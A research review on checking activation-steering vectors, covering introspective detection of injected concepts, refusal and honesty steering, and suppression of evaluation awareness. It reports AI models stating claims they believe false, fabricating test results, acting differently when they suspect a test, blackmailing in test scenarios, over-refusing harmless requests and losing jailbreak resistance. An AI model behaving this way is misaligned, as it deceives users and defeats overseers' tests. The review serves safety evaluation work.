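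Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed Lindsey's test about 20% of the time, and only when the researchers chose a suitable layer and strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts the test's false-alarm rate at about 0%. In its own experiments on Gemma 3 27B, the average detection rate for 500 concepts was 38.2%, but the rate varied widely between concepts. At the same layer and strength, the model reported 55 of them at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. It easily detected concrete, distinctive concepts such as garlic and scorpions. The concepts it never reported included abstract ones such as irony and karma, but also everyday objects such as pillows and mirrors.

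The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model reports steering. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a Qwen model's context. The model reported 0.3% of the injections at first, and 39.9% after it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, but if one context in 100 contained an injection, at most 40% of the model's reports would be right. The researchers also converted activations from intermediate layers into scores for possible next words. These scores clearly showed the injection, but the signal weakened in the last layers, so a monitor that reads activations might do better than one that relies on the model's answer.

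Researchers disagree about what models' reports of their internal states mean. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, and to come from inside the network rather than from the model's own output. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the state as its own, but did not show this directly. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on large open models. The models often detected an anomaly without identifying it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This suggests that the models detect a general anomaly first and guess the concept afterwards.

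Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that the signal is not purely generic. They injected one of nine possible concepts, and the model's guesses carried 1.05 bits of information about which one, about a third of the log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits that perfect identification would carry. This is too much to be noise, but it still leaves the concept uncertain most of the time. The two findings are compatible if the model detects the anomaly and identifies the concept through partly separate mechanisms.

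A general anomaly signal would be more useful for detecting steering, because it might also work on vectors that nobody had anticipated. But it might not cover every direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's Gemma model failed to detect random vectors, partly because it had learned to ignore them.

### Warnings before the text breaks

Utility log-odds can give the earliest warning. Before the model generates any steered text, an engineer can compute them for fixed answers at a series of strengths and stop where utility begins to fall. This protects the average prompt, but the cylinder experiments show that averages predict single cases poorly. Measuring the vector's orthogonal component also requires no generated text, and it is specific to the prompt. But it requires a version of the prompt that asks for the concept, and an engineer who has one could often use it instead of steering. It also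 requires knowing the vector, which an outside monitor may not.

A model's report of an injection also comes before any damage to the text, but the model fails to report most injections, and the steering acts on the same network that produces the report. A vector that made the model deny anomalies would disable this warning, much as a steering vector made the internal probe give a wrong reading in Alam's video experiment.

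The 26 features in Llama become active later. They were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in answers without a restart, so they can warn of a restart, but only once the model has drifted off topic. Restart phrases, loops, changes of language and answers that hit the length limit only confirm that something has already gone wrong. They are still worth checking, preferably with an unsteered copy of the model, because Llama restarted more often on off-topic text when it was not being steered.

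It is unclear how much warning even the early signals would give. Most of these experiments order the stages by steering strength, and a strongly steered answer may break down without drifting first. A direct test would measure the warning time in each steered answer as the number of tokens between a signal crossing its threshold and the text first becoming incoherent. Steering can also remove a model's safety behaviour while its text stays fluent, so answers that never become incoherent would need a different test.

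## Checks on interventions meant to improve safety

A model can be dishonest and still coherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to hide its mistakes from users, and a judge model scored its answers 24 out of 100 for honesty and 94 for coherence. When they instructed it to report truthfully, the scores were 93 and 95. Because the results of a coherence check would barely differ between the two cases, anyone who steers a model for safety also needs rules about the behaviour itself.

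### What should change and what should stay the same

For honesty, the natural rule is that a model's statements should match its beliefs. The MASK benchmark tests this by asking the model what it believes, then pressing it to say something else. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports the share of 904 prompts on which the model did not contradict its stated belief. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than other recent Claude models. When asked to in system prompts, it wrote that the moon landing was faked, though it recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false.

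A correct honesty vector must raise the MASK score without changing the model's beliefs. The score alone can't confirm this, because a vector that convinced the model the landing was faked, or reduced its answer to gibberish, would also remove the contradiction between what the model says and what it believes. An engineer therefore has to record the model's beliefs before steering and compare them with its beliefs afterwards.

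Whether a model refuses should depend on what the request asks for. This rule resembles a symmetry, because changing the surrounding text should not change the decision. Steering against unnecessary refusals must make the model answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, while it still refuses harmful requests however they are worded.

Steering a character trait should change the model's tone without changing its facts or decisions. A model steered to be more compassionate, for example, should still recommend the same dose of a medicine. But steering can affect behaviour in unexpected ways. In Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, according to a summary by Failure First, steering towards peaceful or relaxed moods made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards negative moods had the opposite effect. A test that measured only mood would have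 missed these changes in behaviour.

Awareness of being tested is a special case because the invariant is what researchers want to measure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" to mean that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a model has this property, a vector that removes the belief should not change its behaviour. If its behaviour does change, either the model was behaving differently because it believed it was being tested, or the vector had a side effect.

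### Steering that passes the ordinary tests

Models trained for safety sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to do this less often. They wanted steering to be specific, meaning that it changes only what it should, and they tested three kinds of specificity:

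- general: the model keeps its fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability
- control: it still refuses plainly harmful requests
- robust: it still refuses them when they come with a jailbreak, a text written to get round a model's safeguards

They compared five steering methods, including difference-of-means vectors, vectors from a probe, trained vectors, and a method that removes the overlap between the directions for false and genuine refusals. In the main experiments, every method also included some way of preserving genuine refusals. The table shows results before and after steering with difference-of-means vectors. Safety is one minus a classifier's harmfulness score for the answers.

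| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Across all 20 combinations of method and model, safety on plain requests changed by −0.10 to +0.05. With jailbreaks, it fell in every combination, by 0.05 to 0.30. Fluency and benchmark scores mostly held up, so an engineer who ran only the usual tests would have approved most of these vectors.

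The plain-request test was also easier to pass than it looks, because the selection process had already favoured vectors that did well on it. Goyal and Daumé used 100 validation examples to choose each vector's strength and position, maximising the gap between how often the model answered harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones. They did not use the jailbreak test to select vectors.

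On Qwen, a trained vector cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 62% to 33% and made the text much less fluent. But it lowered safety under jailbreaks by only 0.05, while the other four methods lowered it by 0.12 to 0.18. A fluency check would therefore have flagged the vector that weakened this defence least and passed the other four methods. The trained vector's drop in safety may have been smaller because a broken model writes less usable text of any kind, including harmful text.

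Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in Qwen's activations. Along the two directions in which the activations vary most, harmful requests with a jailbreak lie close to harmless requests, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests may affect both. If so, a detector of abnormal activations could easily miss the problem, because the activations resemble those of ordinary text. But two directions out of thousands are weak evidence, and other directions presumably separate the two kinds of request, since the unsteered model still handled many of the jailbreaks safely.

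### Steering only some tokens

The vectors in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* act on every request, harmful or not. Herbster and colleagues tried to limit side effects by steering only the tokens that seemed to need it. They trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers, using 50 scenarios, and took the unit vector v along its weights as the steering direction. A token's position along that direction is ρ = h·v, and the classifier's threshold is m. If ρ is below m, one of their methods moves the token to a fixed target s, and the other reflects it across the threshold:

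target: h' = h + (s − ρ)v

mirror: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

If ρ is above m, neither method does anything. For comparison, they also added the same vector to every token.

With the threshold at 0 and α = 1, the mirror method moves a token from −3 to 3. The best setting for honesty in Llama 3.3 70B was α = 4, which moves that token to 21 but moves a token at −0.1 to only 0.7. As a result, the tokens that looked most dishonest before steering look most honest after it. The target method's best setting was just as extreme, with s at 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers. This standard deviation comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens, so the setting is closer to normal than it sounds. If each answer had 100 tokens that varied independently, 36 of these standard deviations would equal 3.6 standard deviations of a single token.

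GPT-oss-120B, a large open model, scored the answers for honesty or compassion and separately for coherence, which covered fluency, structure, grammar and relevance. The bad prompt in the table told the model being tested to conceal its mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
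| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad prompt, same vector at every token | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Bad prompt, target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Steering recovered much of the lost honesty and most of the lost compassion. Coherence stayed high partly because Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence obtained with the good prompt.

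The selective methods preserved other abilities better than adding the same vector at every token, which lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks and produced the most repetition in long conversations. The mirror method did the least damage. The target method also did well, except when steering Llama for honesty. In that case, ordinary text fell near or below the threshold, which is in effect a detector, so the method produced false positives and steered tokens that had nothing to do with lying.

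The honesty gains also depended on steering the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer tokens, honesty reached just 38 to 42. The prompt contains the instruction to conceal, so the vector may work partly by weakening the model's understanding of it.

Other experiments make this less likely to be the full explanation. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made a Llama model less honest, the same honesty vector raised its MASK score from 46% to 79%. In a game where two impostors must deceive the rest of the crew, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95%. The win rate would also rise if steering just made the impostors play badly, so the MASK result is better evidence. Herbster and colleagues leave refusal, where Goyal and Daumé found the hidden harm, to future work.

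### Steering during laboratory evaluations

AI companies also steer models to see how they behave when they don't suspect a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has a section on suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. The section covers automated audits, scenarios that tempt the model to act against its operators, tests of deception and flattery, and a biology knowledge test.

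Suppressing the model's recognition of tests led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or that noticing that something looks like a test might be part of how it recognises misuse. If the second explanation is right, the vector removed a working safeguard, and the increase is weak evidence about ordinary use. Neither explanation covers a third possibility, that steering put the model into an abnormal state in which it behaved badly for unrelated reasons.

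Suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models, according to Claude Mythos Preview's review of a draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested the third possibility on GLM-5, an open-weight model. They repeated Anthropic's method in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail, as Smith summarises in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. For comparison, they made vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a book on the top shelf and one about a book on the bottom. The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector for test awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. Steering towards the top shelf often made the model say it was being evaluated, and it did not blackmail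 anyone. Some effects also reversed as the steering strength increased.

Smith correctly concludes that unrelated vectors are not a neutral baseline, but this is also why they are useful as controls. They show how large an effect can arise without any intended connection to test awareness. One control vector is too few to show this reliably. The ranking argument behind conformal thresholds implies that a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 control vectors.

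Random vectors are a weaker control than a vector made from two real sentences, such as the bookshelf vector. A random vector lies mostly outside the few directions in which activations normally vary, while one made from real sentences is more likely to lie along directions the model uses. A test-awareness vector could therefore have a larger effect than every random vector but no more effect than the bookshelf vector.

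Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses another method to look for hidden motives, which reads activations without changing them. The method relies on natural language autoencoders, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One network turns an activation into a written description, another turns the description back into an activation, and the two are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 reported results from tests it had never run, and the descriptions of its activations labeled the passage as fabricated.

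Reading an activation can't push it off the manifold, but doing so doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test. According to cheema, the Mythos 5.2 card reports that awareness of being evaluated influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Changing the prompt can provide part of that estimate without any steering. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured its behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

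Pairs of prompts like these could also be used to check steering. If a vector suppresses test awareness, the steered model should take the shortcut about equally often with and without the extra line. The shared rate may not be 34%, because the model may have had some suspicion that it was being tested even without the line. A vector that made the model unable to do the task would also close the gap, so the check needs to include a capability test.

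### A combined test

These experiments suggest a procedure for testing a safety vector:

1. Before steering, write down which behaviours should change and which should not.
2. Run the unsteered model on every test, more than once, to measure its ordinary variation.
3. Steer at a range of strengths, in both directions, and choose a strength using one set of prompts.
4. Repeat with at least 19 control vectors of the same length, made from unrelated pairs of sentences, and with some random ones. If the vector is an SAE feature, add features that are about equally active on the same prompts.
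5. Measure how far the steered activations are from normal ones.
6. Ask pairs of questions whose answers should agree.
7. Run capability tests and hard safety tests that played no part in choosing the strength.

The strength range matters because, as Hewitt showed, one vector can steer for different tasks at different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered for their own task but steered for an unrelated one when added together. An engineer who combines an honesty vector with a refusal vector therefore has to test the combination as well as each vector alone.

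The distance in step 5 is most informative in later layers, where it shows whether the model has brought the activation back to a normal region. At the steered layer, it partly measures the size of the push, which the engineer already knows. Herbster and colleagues' set-up provides a good baseline, because the same model with the good prompt is honest without steering. They measured how far their methods moved the activations, but that doesn't show whether the resulting activations were normal. A natural language autoencoder's reconstruction error might also serve as a distance score, since an unusual activation may be hard to reconstruct from a description. Like an SAE, it would probably miss a push towards a familiar concept.

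| Part of the test | What it can catch | What it can miss | Use on language models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | Faults the model already had | The difference between a targeted effect and the effect of any push | Goyal and Daumé, Herbster and colleagues |
| Control vectors | Effects that unrelated pushes also produce | Side effects specific to the safety vector | UK AI Security Institute, on GLM-5 |
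| Range of strengths | Reversals, sudden failures | Failures on prompts outside the set | Most steering studies |
| Activation distance | Unfamiliar internal states | Harmful changes within the normal region | Steering limits and repair, rarely as an alarm |
| Consistency pairs | Statements that contradict beliefs, answers that depend on wording | Consistent but wrong behaviour | MASK with honesty steering |
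| Capability tests | Lost knowledge or skill | Lost safety | Goyal and Daumé, Herbster and colleagues |
| Hard safety tests | Weakened safeguards | Attacks unlike those in the test | Goyal and Daumé |

Nobody seems to have run all of these checks on the same vector. The largest gap is in the consistency pairs, because nobody has tried the rules for negation and probability on safety steering. Laboratories already use some tests of this form on unsteered models. Anthropic asks Claude to grade the same transcript twice, saying once that Claude wrote it and once that another company's model did. The grades should be equal, and for Mythos 5.1 they differed by 0.1 points out of 10.

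False alarms add up across checks, as they do across residuals: six checks at five strengths, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will set off 1.5 alarms on average for a harmless vector. Choosing the strength first, then running the final tests once at that strength on new prompts, is safer. The number of prompts also limits what a safety test can detect. If the unsteered model refuses 90% of 500 harmful requests, the difference between its refusal rate and the steered model's rate on a separate 500 has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. A fall of one or two points would go unnoticed, although using the same requests for both runs usually reduces the error.

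A vector that weakens refusals under a hard safety test is unsafe to use, even if its activations are normal. A large activation distance is only a reason to look more closely, since Herbster and colleagues' extreme settings still produced coherent and more honest answers. How much weight to give a large distance depends partly on what fraction of the tested vectors are bad, as in the earlier base-rate calculation.

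People outside the company can run only some of these tests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic planned to steer Fable 5, without users being able to see it, to make the model less effective at helping to develop advanced AI, and then dropped the plan. A user who suspected such steering would have had no access to the activations, the steering vector or an unsteered copy for comparison. The best available check would have been to compare the quality of the model's work on pairs of equally difficult tasks, one about AI development and one about other software. Even a clear difference would not have shown whether a steering vector, a rewritten prompt or a gap in the model's training caused it.
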